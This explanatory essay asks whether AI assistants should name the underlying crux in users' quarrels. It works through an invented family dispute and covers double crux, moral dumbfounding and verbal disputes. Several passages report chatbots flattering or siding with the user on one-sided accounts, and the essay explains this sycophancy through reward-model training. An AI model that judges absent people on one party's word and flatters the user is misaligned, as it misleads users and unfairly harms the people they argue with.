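# Whether AI assistants should name the underlying crux when users argue past each other

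## When an assistant is asked who is right in a quarrel

When people ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok about a quarrel with a spouse, a colleague or a stranger online, they often want to know who is right. The assistant can pick a side, summarise both, or name the crux, which is the premise that the two people disagree about and on which their conclusions depend.

An invented quarrel makes these answers easier to compare. Maya and her brother Tom disagree about where their mother should live. She is 82, lives alone and fell twice last winter, but she wants to stay in her house. Tom wants to move her into a care home and says it would be reckless to leave her where she is. Maya opposes the move, which she calls abandonment.

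"Mum isn't a burden to get rid of," Maya tells Tom, who never called her a burden. "Pretending she's fine won't stop the next fall," he answers, though Maya drove their mother to hospital after the second fall and never pretended she was fine. Maya believes that their mother has said where she wants to live and that overriding her would be a betrayal. Tom believes the house is dangerous for her. Both views can be true, so Maya can defend hers all evening without addressing his. People argue past each other in this sense when each answers a claim the other did not make. This is easy for Maya and Tom to miss because they are both talking about the same house and the same mother.

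### Who is in the conversation

An assistant's knowledge of the quarrel depends on who is typing. Suppose Maya asks alone after a bad phone call. The assistant has her message, perhaps some notes saved from her earlier chats, and broad knowledge about ageing parents, but it has not heard from Tom. It cannot tell whether he said "we should move her" or "we should visit some homes", whether Maya left out one of the falls, or what the doctor advised. It can make a fair guess at a worried son's reasons, but Tom may have others.

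A quarrel in which a user asks who is right is probably the most common setting for this problem. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, found that 27% of online US adults had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one personal purpose, on a list that ranged from relationship advice to plain amusement. Of that group, 53% agreed that they turn to AI for advice on difficult situations with other people, or about one in seven of all online US adults. About 31% had used it to explore how to deal with a major family issue. These questions do not separate people who wanted a ruling from people who wanted help with what to say next.

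The logs come from *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Anthropic took a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from separate users, and classified them automatically. In roughly 6%, the person wanted guidance on what to do in their own life, and 12% of those, about 4,500 conversations, were about relationships. In these, Claude commonly made the mistake of agreeing outright that the other party was in the wrong when it had only the user's account.

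An assistant's advice about a quarrel also affects the other party. The Irish Times' *It’s like my husband has got himself an AI therapist* (2026) quotes a wife who now feels "very judged by AI". For *ChatGPT Is Blowing Up Marriages*, Harrison Dupré interviewed more than a dozen people who believe that chatbots played a key role in the end of a marriage or long relationship. One husband said of his wife's sessions, "It’s only giving her back what she’s putting in." Harrison Dupré sought out break-ups, so the interviews don't show how often this happens. The article also acknowledges that some of the marriages may really have been bad and the advice sound. In *From Content to Strategy* (2026), a study of AI-guided communication, however, several participants said that during conflicts with parents or partners the AI offered interpretations that helped them see the situation differently, though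 about half of all participants noticed little or no effect on their relationships. An assistant that has heard only one side can evidently still help the user imagine the other.

Maya might instead paste in both accounts, such as a week of text messages with Tom. This gives the assistant Tom's own words, which helps, but Maya chose the week, wrote the question and reads the answer, and Tom cannot correct anything. A reporter tried something similar in Michigan Public's *He said, she said, it said* (2025), a story from the US broadcaster NPR. She recorded a tense conversation with her boyfriend, David, and uploaded the transcript to ChatGPT. It described her as the one doing the emotional labour, and gave much the same answer when she pressed for something more objective. She got an answer she found accurate only after she told ChatGPT to avoid blame, pasted in a message from David and asked,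 "What's missing on my end?" This is one couple, and the reporter was deliberately experimenting, but the first transcript already included David's side in his own words and the reply still wasn't even-handed. How she put the question seems to have mattered a good deal.

In the third setting, both people are in the chat, so the assistant can check its guesses. It can ask Tom whether he would drop the plan if a carer slept in the house, and ask Maya whether she would accept the move if their mother came to agree with it. Tom can also speak for himself instead of depending on Maya's paraphrase. The assistant still can't find out what each would say without the other watching, or learn decades of family history. It also can't hear from the mother, who isn't in the chat even though the decision is about her life.

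OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) announced shared conversations for up to twenty invited people and listed "settling a friendly debate with an impartial referee" among the uses. ChatGPT did not draw on anyone's personal memory in these chats, so a member who had confided in it for months had no advantage. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) noted at the launch that most users so far preferred to talk to AI one-on-one. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody could start or join a group chat from 9 July 2026.

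At least some couples have used ChatGPT to settle arguments. Volpe, in *The couples using ChatGPT as their therapist*, describes Nick Sadler, a film producer who fell out with his wife over a Saturday. He thought they were keeping the weekend free of plans, while she thought the time was available and put a short visit on the calendar, which he read as disregard for his schedule. In a group chat, he told ChatGPT to act as a neutral mediator. It replied that both had behaved logically on their own understanding, and that "this is not primarily a respect problem. It’s a classification problem." That comes close to naming a crux, because it moved the argument from whether she respected his time to whether an empty Saturday counts as taken. The account is Sadler's, however, and he is an AI enthusiast who wrote the instructions himself. In *Scaffolded Vulnerability* (2026), couples who used a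 chatbot together as part of a study also asked it outright for advice, and participants remarked that it encouraged them to validate each other's feelings and not to fixate on who was right.

An assistant can get only one side of a quarrel even when both people are present. Harrison Dupré obtained a recording of two married women in a car, in which the driver told ChatGPT's voice mode her complaints and asked for an analysis as if "a million therapists" were going to weigh in. ChatGPT said that most marriage therapists would probably consider her wife's responses unfair and emotionally harmful. Her wife, listening in the passenger seat, tried now and then to interrupt the lecture.

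On the social network X, the quarrel may also have an audience. Anyone can tag Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI, under a post and get a public reply. Grok can read the thread, which may contain most of the quarrel if the two people are strangers. But it has little information about who they are, and people who argue in public are partly arguing for the onlookers.

In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 79.8% of the prompts were replies inside an existing thread. A language model sorted the prompts by purpose, labelling 17.8% as requests to verify something and 12.5% as "debate". The debate class includes "Who is right?", but also requests for supporting arguments and the question of whether Messi or Ronaldo is the better footballer, so the share of it that asked for a ruling on a live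 quarrel is unknown. Many of the people who asked "Is this true?" were presumably also trying to win an argument.

In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) gathered over a million posts from 182,707 threads and concluded that users frequently treat Grok as an "authoritative arbiter" in polarising debates. They based this on topic clusters and on reading examples, and did not count the requests for a ruling. In one example, a user asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates Grok would choose, considering "strictly" competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok narrowly favoured one. The user had set the criteria in advance, but two Nigerian voters might well disagree about which criteria to use.

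### Five ways to answer

Faced with Maya and Tom, an assistant has five main options.

| Reply | What Maya and Tom might read |
|---|---|
| Verdict | "Tom is right. After two falls in one winter, leaving her alone in that house is too dangerous." |
| Summary of both sides | "Maya wants to respect your mother's wishes, and Tom wants to keep her safe. You both care about her a great deal." |
| Crux naming | "You both accept that she wants to stay and that the house is risky. You differ over whether her wish should decide the matter when following it could badly hurt her." |
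| Conditional verdict | "If her wish should decide even at that risk, Maya is right and she should stay. If danger this serious outweighs her wish, Tom is right and she should move." |
| Refusal | "I can't judge a family matter like this. Her doctor or a social worker may be able to help you." |

Neither the summary nor the crux-naming reply takes a side. The summary only repeats what Maya and Tom have been telling each other, so they could both accept it and carry on as before. The crux-naming reply adds something neither of them had said, which is that they agree about the danger and about what their mother wants.

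Naming the crux is also riskier, because the assistant can get it wrong. Maya may blame both falls on a loose carpet that has since been removed, and think the house is safe enough. In that case, she and Tom disagree about the danger, and the assistant has led them to argue about autonomy when they should be asking a doctor or an occupational therapist about falls. A conditional verdict carries the same risk, since it depends on the same crux and only adds what follows from each answer. An assistant can also name the crux and then give a verdict by saying which answer seems better supported.

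Schemes for scoring assistants do not always have a category for a reply that names the crux. *Fact-check? True!* (2026) covers people who tag Grok to verify a post, and sorts Grok's replies into true, false, unclear, and refused or hedged. Those four categories are enough when the question is whether a photograph is genuine, but the crux-naming reply to Maya and Tom would probably be marked "unclear", along with replies that just give no clear answer.

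### Where the reply comes from

Each of these assistants runs on a language model, a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers build it by running it over an enormous quantity of writing and adjusting billions of internal numbers to improve its predictions. To reply, the program picks a likely next word, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete. A model trained only to predict text is not yet an assistant. It might continue Maya's message with advice, an angry answer from a brother, or three more paragraphs of complaint in Maya's voice, because the writing it learned from contains all of these.

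Further training narrows the range. Developers show the model examples of good replies, then collect ratings. In the standard method, a human rater reads a message with two possible replies and marks the better one. The developers use many thousands of these choices to train a second program, called a reward model, to score any reply. The wider the gap between two replies' scores, the higher the estimated chance that a rater would choose the higher-scoring one. The developers then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring replies more often.

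The model therefore learns to give the replies that raters prefer. If they read Maya's message and prefer the warm reply that agrees with her, agreement scores well, and Tom has no part in the rating. This is one suspected cause of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the merits justify. Raters told to mark down one-sided judgements will instead teach a model to hedge, possibly even when one person in the quarrel is plainly at fault.

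The rater can also be an AI. To improve Claude's relationship advice, Anthropic invented scenarios in which the user pushes back or gives a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two responses to each, and a separate copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles. A developer using this method has to decide what a good answer to a quarrel looks like, and the model will then give that kind of answer to many people.

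When Maya asks who is right, the assistant could tell her, name the premise on which she and Tom differ and leave the judgement to them, or do both. The choice depends on whether a model can find that premise, particularly from one side's account, whether hearing it helps two angry people, and how often a quarrel has a right answer that one of them needs to hear.

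## What a crux is

Maya and Tom disagree about several things, including how dangerous the house is, what Tom meant on the phone and how much their mother's wish should count. They could settle some of these and still disagree about the move. A premise is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would change their conclusion. A double crux is a disputed premise that is a crux for both people.

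The terms come from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Duncan Sabien wrote up its technique in 2017, using the example of two people who disagree about claim A, that middle-school pupils should wear uniforms. They look for a second claim, B, on which they also disagree, for instance that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge each other by their clothes. B is a double crux if the supporter of uniforms would give up A on learning that B is false, and the opponent would accept A on learning that B is true. Settling B either way would then change one person's mind about A, and the two would agree. Sabien counts finding B as progress even before anyone checks it, because the two people now agree about what the answer depends on.

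The technique has five steps. The partners find a disagreement, which may only be a difference in confidence, such as 60% against 90%. They make it specific by defining their terms and choosing a test case. For example, whether Steve should have said hello yesterday is easier to judge than whether he should be more sociable. Each partner then lists what would change their own mind, and they compare lists. They imagine a candidate crux being true and then false, and watch for hesitation. If someone imagines B is false and still believes A, B isn't their crux. Then they repeat the process, often replacing B with a more concrete C or D, until they reach something they can look up or test.

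The method is easiest when both people know it and have agreed to use it, which CFAR calls the strong version. In the weak version only one of them does, and the essay warns that an angry person may take a request for their underlying reasons as a trap. In a three-person variant, whoever is talking least works out how the other two are talking past each other and offers a translation. An assistant's job in a quarrel is similar, but in the three-person variant both people are present to correct the translation.

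CFAR's evidence is its workshop experience, and by the essay's own account, finding cruxes is the part CFAR teaches least well. A later handbook version, Sabien's *Double Crux*, is still labeled "Preliminary/tentative".

### Two definitions from AI research

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, apply the idea to one language model that answers the same question many times. The answers vary, partly because the model picks its words with some randomness. They define a crux as a sub-question on which the answers differ and which may have changed the conclusion. In a forecast of whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy, for example, the importance of a rival's recent bankruptcy is a crux if the answers differ on it and the difference may have changed the forecast. The airline's cash isn't a crux if every answer assumes the same thing about it,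 however much cash matters to the airline.

This differs from CFAR's definition when everyone agrees on a premise. Tom would probably drop his plan if he learned that his mother had never fallen, so the falls are a crux for him. But Maya accepts that the falls happened, so they are neither a double crux nor a crux under Reber and colleagues' definition. Reber and colleagues used their method to show that models are poor at predicting their own cruxes. The method also compares answers that reach the same conclusion for different reasons. An aunt might side with Maya only because she thinks the family can't afford a care home. If Maya thinks they can, the two disagree about that even though both oppose the move.

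Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, define a crux more loosely, as a disputed premise, inference step or subquestion drawn from the mismatch between two arguments, whether or not anyone's conclusion depends on it. Whether Maya ever "pretended" that her mother was fine would qualify, because Tom asserts it and Maya denies it, though settling it would not change either's view on the move. The loose definition suits their experiment, in which two AI models with different answers to an exam question argue over several rounds to help a weaker judge, and a useless crux wastes only one round. Maya may get only one reply and act on it, so the counterfactual condition is worth keeping for a quarrel.

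Their mention of inference steps is useful, though, because two people can accept the same premises and disagree about what follows. Maya and Tom might both think their mother has an even chance of a bad fall this year and that she wants to stay, yet draw opposite conclusions. The inference step can be written as a premise, "if the risk is that high, she should move", which Tom accepts and Maya rejects, and that premise can then be a crux.

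### What people mistake for a crux

A crux has to be a claim that someone in the argument could come to accept or reject, such as "Her wish should decide the matter even if she may be badly hurt." "This is really about independence versus safety" may sound perceptive, but it only gives the topic, which isn't something Maya and Tom can change their minds about.

The strongest argument on one side may not be a crux either. Tom's strongest argument might be the medical evidence on what a broken hip does to people over eighty. Maya could accept all of it and still oppose the move, because she doubts that her mother will fall again. CFAR describes how tedious it is to listen to someone prove a side point that could never have changed your mind, and recommends telling them so.

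A misunderstanding is also different from a crux, because a crux remains after each person can state the other's view correctly. Maya's line about a burden answers something Tom never said, and once she learns that he doesn't think it, they still disagree about the move. Sometimes clearing up a misunderstanding ends the quarrel. If Maya pictures a locked ward when Tom means a flat with a warden downstairs, they may not disagree at all. This is why the technique puts definitions near the start, and CFAR regards a disagreement that ends there as a success.

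Finally, people have interests, meaning things they want from any settlement. Suppose Tom takes most of his mother's night-time calls and badly needs sleep. If a paid alarm service took the calls, he might stop pressing for the move without changing his mind about anything he and Maya have argued about. An assistant that looked only for cruxes would miss this solution.

### The quarrel in numbers

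Whether a premise is a crux for someone depends on what else they believe, as a small calculation shows. The score for moving the mother is 40r − w, where r is her chance of a serious fall at home in a given year and w is the weight a person gives to her wish to stay. A positive score favours the move. The 40 puts danger on the same scale as the wish, so a certain fall would count for 40 points. Suppose Maya and Tom agree on the 40.

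Tom thinks the risk is 0.5 and gives the wish a weight of 10, so his score is 20 − 10 = +10. Maya thinks the risk is 0.1. The table shows her with two different weights, and shows what happens when she and Tom each use the other's numbers.

| | Own numbers | With the other's r | With the other's w | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom, if Maya's w is 15 | +10 | −6 | +5 | −11 |
| Maya, w = 15 | −11 | +5 | −6 | +10 |
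| Tom, if Maya's w is 30 | +10 | −6 | −10 | −26 |
| Maya, w = 30 | −26 | −10 | −6 | +10 |

If Maya gives the wish a weight of 15, swapping her estimate of the risk with Tom's would reverse both decisions, so Tom would leave his mother at home and Maya would move her. The risk is therefore a double crux. They also disagree about how much the wish should count, but this is not a crux because swapping their weights would change neither decision.

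If Maya's weight is 30, accepting either her estimate of the risk or her weight would change Tom's mind. Maya would still say no if she accepted just one of his numbers, since she would be at −10 with his risk and −6 with his weight, so there is no double crux. An assistant that told them "it comes down to how likely she is to fall" would be right about Tom but wrong about Maya, who would not change her mind even if the doctor confirmed Tom's figure.

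Suppose a third Maya shares Tom's risk of 0.5 and has a weight of 30. The reply that they agree about the danger and differ over the wish is correct for her and Tom. Her score is −10, and swapping her weight with Tom's changes the sign of both their scores. All three Mayas could type the same opening message, so an assistant would have to ask Maya what she would want if the risk turned out to be as high as Tom thinks.

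Two people can settle a real double crux and still disagree if the answer falls between their thresholds. Each person favours moving once r is above w/40, which is 0.25 for Tom and 0.375 for Maya if her weight is 15. Suppose an occupational therapist puts the risk at 0.3 and they both accept that estimate. Tom's score is now +2 and Maya's is −3, so they still disagree about the move. The only reason is the difference in their weights, which didn't matter before.

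### When no single premise decides it

The Maya with a weight of 30 holds her view on two premises, either of which is enough by itself. People often have many more. CFAR mentions someone with "eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient". That person could lose any three reasons and keep the conclusion, but would give it up on losing a fourth. None of the eight is a crux, even though the view depends entirely on them.

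An assistant could name the smallest set of premises that would have to change together. This is easy for Maya, whose set consists of the risk and the weight. For the person with eight reasons, there are 70 sets of four, and a list that long wouldn't be useful. CFAR advises partners to say openly that there is no single crux and continue however seems best, if necessary by working on one person's cruxes while the other has none.

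That advice suits an assistant too. "Tom would change his mind on either point, but Maya only on both" is accurate, and Tom can see from it that winning the argument about falls won't be enough. The danger is that an assistant will pick the most prominent premise and present it as decisive because a single crux makes a neater reply. So the objection is a reason for an assistant to name a single crux less often, but it can still use the counterfactual test to decide when to hold back.

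### When the reasons come afterwards

CFAR holds that people are much better placed than others to know the structure of their own beliefs. Experiments on moral dumbfounding, in which people keep a moral judgement even when they can't give a reason for it, cast doubt on this.

In the original 2000 study, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues used a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. When people condemned this, the interviewer countered their reasons with details from the story. *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* (Royzman, Kim and Leeman, 2015) reports that only 20% said it was OK at the start, and 32% at the end. Many ended up saying they just knew it was wrong. Haidt concluded that a quick feeling produces the judgement and the reasons come later. If Maya's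 opposition works like that, an assistant could name her stated premise, a doctor could refute it, and she would find another.

Royzman and colleagues suspected that people didn't believe the story. When they repeated the interview, none of the 21 people who disapproved of the act accepted that it would have no bad consequences. Seventeen had also given reasons that the interviewer's argument didn't address, such as that the pair had risked emotional harm, even if none followed. Fifteen of them withdrew at least one such reason under questioning, and 13 then said they had no reason at all. When asked about this later, most said they had felt pressed to do so or had thought they were supposed to assume no harm. In a further study of 53 students, only one condemned the act, accepted that it was harmless, believed that harmless acts can't be wrong, and kept all three views after an interviewer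 pointed out the conflict.

A group led by Cillian McHugh replied in *Reasons or rationalizations* (2020) that endorsing a reason doesn't prove that a judgement rests on it. The person should also be able to put the reason into words and apply it consistently in other situations. The group later used a stricter measure, counting only people who chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason". In *Just wrong?* (2023), McHugh, Zhang and colleagues report that 21 of 42 Chinese students and 89 of 181 Indian participants did so at least once across four stories, including one about a man who steals a drug to save his wife. On any one story, between 11% and 31% of each group did. *Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* reports an experiment with 1,686 people in which extra demands on attention made people less likely to give reasons but didn't change their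 judgements. A furious phone call about a parent presumably also demands attention, so people may be less likely to give reasons during one.

Dumbfounding therefore seems to be real but less common than Haidt's figures suggested. Researchers also wrote stories like Julie and Mark's to remove the usual reasons, whereas Maya can reason from two falls, a stated wish and a lifetime with her mother. Her stated reason may still not be her real one, but an assistant can use the counterfactual definition to check. It can ask whether she would accept the move if the therapist put the risk at one in two. If she wouldn't, the risk isn't her crux. It can also test her principle on another case by asking whether their mother's wishes should decide if she keeps driving, as well as where she lives. Maya may predict her own reactions badly, so her answers are evidence of her crux but don't prove it.

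In Royzman's interviews, people under pressure disowned reasons they still held. If an assistant asks Maya for her reasons and rebuts each one as she gives it, she may disown her real crux too.

### When the answer moves people only a little

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the most careful attempt to measure cruxes. The researchers brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. The 11 sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting events, and the 11 concerned participants were specialists. Over eight weeks in spring 2023, they read, argued online and met in pairs to summarise each other's views and then look for cruxes that would be settled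 by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250.

The organisers scored the best candidate questions by how much the answer would change people's estimates on average, weighted by how likely each answer was. In an invented example of what they hoped to find, Alice puts the risk of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is about 90% likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030, and very unlikely if it doesn't. They disagree about the risk because Alice gives that growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Once they know whether it has happened, their estimates of the risk will be nearly the same.

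The real participants found nothing like this. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between the estimates of the median pair of sceptic and concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. If the answer were yes, the median sceptic's estimate would be 1%, ten times as high as if it were no, but the concerned group's median would be 25%. Other questions moved only one side. If respected AI safety researchers changed their minds about the danger, the concerned group's median would fall to 6%, while the sceptics' would stay at 0.1%.

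By the end, the sceptics' median had risen from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Several of those who changed their estimates gave the news as their reason. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the remaining gap.

The result is partly arithmetic, because a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% therefore can't consistently give more than a one-in-ten chance of ending up above 1%. The questions also had to be settled by 2030, which leaves seventy years of the forecast unresolved. Maya and Tom, by contrast, can have the house assessed next week. They are choosing between two options, and a modest shift in the estimated risk may be enough to change what one of them chooses.

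"Crux" also has a different meaning in this study, where it covers any question whose answer would shift someone's estimate, even slightly. By the counterfactual definition, a question that leaves one person near 1% and the other near 25% is hardly a double crux. The study is therefore weak evidence that settling a double crux fails to move people, and better evidence that capable people can search for one for weeks without finding it. An assistant should be at least as ready to report that it hasn't found one.

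Searching for a crux can be worthwhile even if nobody changes sides. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, heard from 29 scholars who had done joint research with people they disagreed with. The scholars rarely abandoned their theories, but most often came away with a deeper understanding of the problem. One of them said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." All 29 had finished or nearly finished their projects, so people whose collaborations collapsed might be less positive.

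The AI forecasters also estimated the chance of a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%, so a large part of their disagreement was about when and how badly things would go wrong. The two groups reasoned from different underlying assumptions. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theory, while the concerned group started from how often the arrival of a more intelligent species has wiped out less intelligent ones. Their real disagreement may well be about these starting points, but no test due by 2030 would settle which one to use.

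## Disagreements about facts, values and words

A crux can be a claim about facts, about what matters and how much, or about what a word means. If Maya and Tom differ over how likely their mother is to fall, an occupational therapist can visit the house and give them an estimate. If they differ over whether her wish should outweigh that risk, nobody can look up the answer, but knowing this would at least stop them arguing about side issues such as carpets. If they agree about both and differ only over whether a move counts as "abandonment", they may find they have nothing left to argue about. An assistant could point out the crux in all three cases, but what Maya and Tom can usefully do next depends on which kind it is.

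Teachers of rhetoric in ancient Greece and Rome sorted disputes in a similar way. They used the doctrine of stasis, usually credited to Hermagoras of Temnos in the second century BC, to train advocates to find the point at issue before arguing. A man on trial for murder might deny the killing, admit it but deny that it was murder, admit the murder but plead that he had good reason, or object that the court had no authority to try him. The first three defenses correspond roughly to disagreements about facts, words and values. The objection to the court has a counterpart in families too. Maya and Tom's mother could ask why her children are deciding where she lives.

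### Beliefs and attitudes

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1908–1979) developed an influential modern version of the distinction between facts and values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains, he separated disagreement in belief, in which two people hold beliefs that can't both be true, from disagreement in attitude, in which they want things that can't both happen. If one spouse thinks their anniversary is in June and the other thinks it is in July, they disagree in belief. If one wants a restaurant with music and the other wants a quiet one, they disagree in attitude, and the disagreement ends when both want to go to the same place. In another of his examples, which is closer to Maya and Tom's case, John's mother doesn't want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway, so showing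 him injury statistics wouldn't settle their disagreement.

Stevenson thought that moral arguments almost always contain both kinds of disagreement. When a union and a company argue about pay, they may disagree about the cost of living and what the company can afford, but the union also wants higher wages and the company doesn't. He thought this clash of attitudes makes the argument a moral one. The issue stays open until both sides want the same thing, whether or not they agree on the facts. If Maya and Tom both came to favour a live-in carer, Stevenson would count their dispute as over, even though Maya would still give their mother's wish more weight than Tom does. A summary of his argument from Oxford University Press adds that people's attitudes determine which facts are relevant. Maya and Tom, for example, argue about falls only because they both care whether their mother gets hurt.

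Stevenson also pointed out that a disagreement about someone's attitudes is a disagreement in belief. Suppose Tom thinks their mother says she wants to stay where she is only because she worries about the cost of a care home, and Maya takes her at her word. They disagree about a fact, namely what their mother wants, and one of them could ask her. They could also arrange a month's trial at a care home and see how she likes it. An assistant that treated every mention of a wish as a clash of values would miss a crux that is fairly easy to check.

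Stevenson went further, holding that moral judgements themselves consist at least partly of attitudes. Philosophers still dispute this. On the rival view, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*, Jane, who thinks eating meat is wrong, and Eric, who denies it, have beliefs that can't both be true, just as they would if they disagreed about the age of the Earth. An assistant doesn't have to take a position on this, because on either theory Maya accepts and Tom rejects the claim that "her wish should decide the matter even if she may be badly hurt", so it can be a crux. Everyday English also seems to count both kinds of conflict as disagreement. *It's common sense you don't need to believe to disagree* (2023) reports two studies in which English speakers described people with clashing intentions as disagreeing even when their beliefs didn't clash.

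### Barring the word "abandonment"

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because people disagree about what a word means. He takes an example from the philosopher William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel moves round the trunk, always keeping the trunk between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means being north, east, south and then west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel were, so the argument should end once somebody draws the distinction. A partly verbal dispute also involves a disagreement about something other than the word.

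Chalmers suggests testing whether a dispute is verbal by barring the contested term and any undisputed synonyms. The people arguing then look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that they still disagree about and that is part of the original dispute. If they find one, they have something substantive to discuss, and if they can't, the dispute was probably verbal.

A sentence counts as part of the original dispute if agreeing on whether it is true would lead reasonable people to agree on the original claim too. This is very close to CFAR's test for a double crux, so barring a word from the discussion is also a way to look for a double crux.

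Maya says that moving their mother into a home would be abandonment, and Tom disagrees. Suppose an assistant asks them to continue without "abandon", "desert" or "get rid of". Maya might say, "Once she's in there, we'll hardly ever see her." Tom expects to visit twice a week, so they disagree about what will happen and could draw up a rota. Or she might say, "We'd be making her leave when she's told us she wants to stay." If Tom agrees but thinks the danger justifies it, they disagree about values. Or Maya might expect the visits to continue and mind overriding their mother no more than Tom does, but have always called it abandonment when a parent goes into a home. Then they disagree only about the word, and she has lost one reason to oppose the move.

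Chalmers has a variant for arguments about what something really is, in which each meaning gets its own label. Here, abandonment-1 could mean moving her against her wishes, and abandonment-2 could mean no longer caring for her. Maya and Tom can then agree that his plan is abandonment-1 but not abandonment-2, and discuss whether abandonment-1 is wrong in this case. Numbered labels would look odd in a reply to an upset daughter, but an assistant can say the same thing in ordinary words: "He would be going against her wishes, but he isn't proposing to stop caring for her."

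*Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* (Cohnitz, 2020) argues that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over. An assistant should be careful about doing this in a family dispute because, as Chalmers acknowledges, a good deal can depend on a word. Whether a killing counts as "murder" matters to the person on trial, and people think worse of an act once they call it "torture". If Tom's aunts are going to say that he "abandoned" his mother, he has good reason to care whether that word fits.

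People also argue over words to assign blame or praise. Stevenson used the term "persuasive definition" for giving a familiar word a new meaning while keeping its emotional force. In his example, one man denies that a friend with little schooling is "cultured", and another replies that true culture means imaginative sensitivity, which the friend has in abundance. "The words are prizes," Stevenson wrote. Tom could try this by telling Maya, "Real abandonment is leaving her alone in that house all night." This would tell Maya nothing new about the risk, but it would shift the blame to her. If an assistant rules on what abandonment really is, it in effect decides which of them is to blame.

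The test can also mislead. Vermeulen (2018), in *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness*, argues that accounts such as Chalmers's miss some merely verbal disputes. Chalmers himself describes the opposite problem, which arises in what he calls bedrock disputes, where people run out of words while they still disagree. A follower of Kant, who judges acts by whether they respect certain duties, might argue with someone who judges them by their results. If they can't use "right", they will argue about what people "ought" to do. If they can't use "ought" or any other moral term either, they may be unable to state their disagreement, although they still have one. So if Maya can only say that moving their mother is "just wrong", an assistant shouldn't conclude that she is quibbling over language. Some of the people who told Haidt's interviewers that they just knew Julie and Mark had done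 wrong may also have reached bedrock.

### What counts as good care

Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, describes concepts, including art and democracy, that people can't use properly without endlessly disputing their proper use. People use such a concept to praise an achievement that has several parts. They can reasonably rank the parts in different orders, and new circumstances can unpredictably change what counts as achieving it. They also know that others use the concept differently, and they defend their own use against theirs.

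Gallie's main illustration is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points or judges. Teams become champions by playing best. Every bowler needs some speed, direction and spin, but supporters disagree about which matters most, and each group insists that its own team are the true champions.

"Good care" fits Gallie's description, but "abandonment" doesn't, because it names a failure. One of Gallie's examples is "a good husband". In that example, the second speaker grants that the man was faithful, sober and hard-working, and then adds a "but". Good care for a woman of 82 includes safety, company, respect for her decisions and a familiar place to live. Tom ranks safety highest, while Maya gives priority to respecting the woman's decisions.

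A sceptic could say that Maya and Tom mean different things by "good care" and should use separate terms. Gallie replies that the rivals in his championship are all trying to continue the style of an earlier team that they all admire. Suppose Maya and Tom's mother nursed their grandmother for years. Maya remembers that she never made Gran leave her house, and Tom remembers that she never left Gran alone at night. They both want to do for their mother what she did for hers, and giving each a separate term would hide this. An assistant that learned about the grandmother could point to something they share and say where they differ.

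Gallie doubted that any general principle could show which use of a contested concept is best, but he thought people could still change their minds for good reasons. In his game, a fine performance by one team might win over a wavering supporter of another, unsettle a loyal one, and make a more distant one "sit up and take notice". The waverer's conversion can be justified, given what they already valued, even though the same performance doesn't convert everyone. Tom might, without being irrational, give more weight to his mother's wish after hearing her describe a morning in her own kitchen. So naming a value crux doesn't settle the quarrel, but Maya and Tom can still offer each other reasons.

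### When people share too little

Fogelin (2005) raises a more serious doubt about crux naming in *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*, an essay first published in 1985. He begins with two people discussing errands. One wants to collect the fish last, and the other wants to go to the supermarket last so that the ice cream doesn't melt. They can argue about this because they share many beliefs and preferences that neither needs to mention, and because they agree on how to resolve such questions.

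A deep disagreement is a clash between those background commitments, which Fogelin calls framework propositions. The two sides can be unbiased and consistent, agree on all the facts and still disagree. His examples are abortion and affirmative action quotas.

Fogelin thinks that bringing the background propositions to the surface and discussing them directly sounds attractive but fails in practice. Anyone who asks why a person believes that a fetus has an immortal soul will find a system of beliefs, models and ways of living that support one another, not an isolated premise to examine. He concludes that no rational procedure can resolve such a disagreement, which leaves only persuasion.

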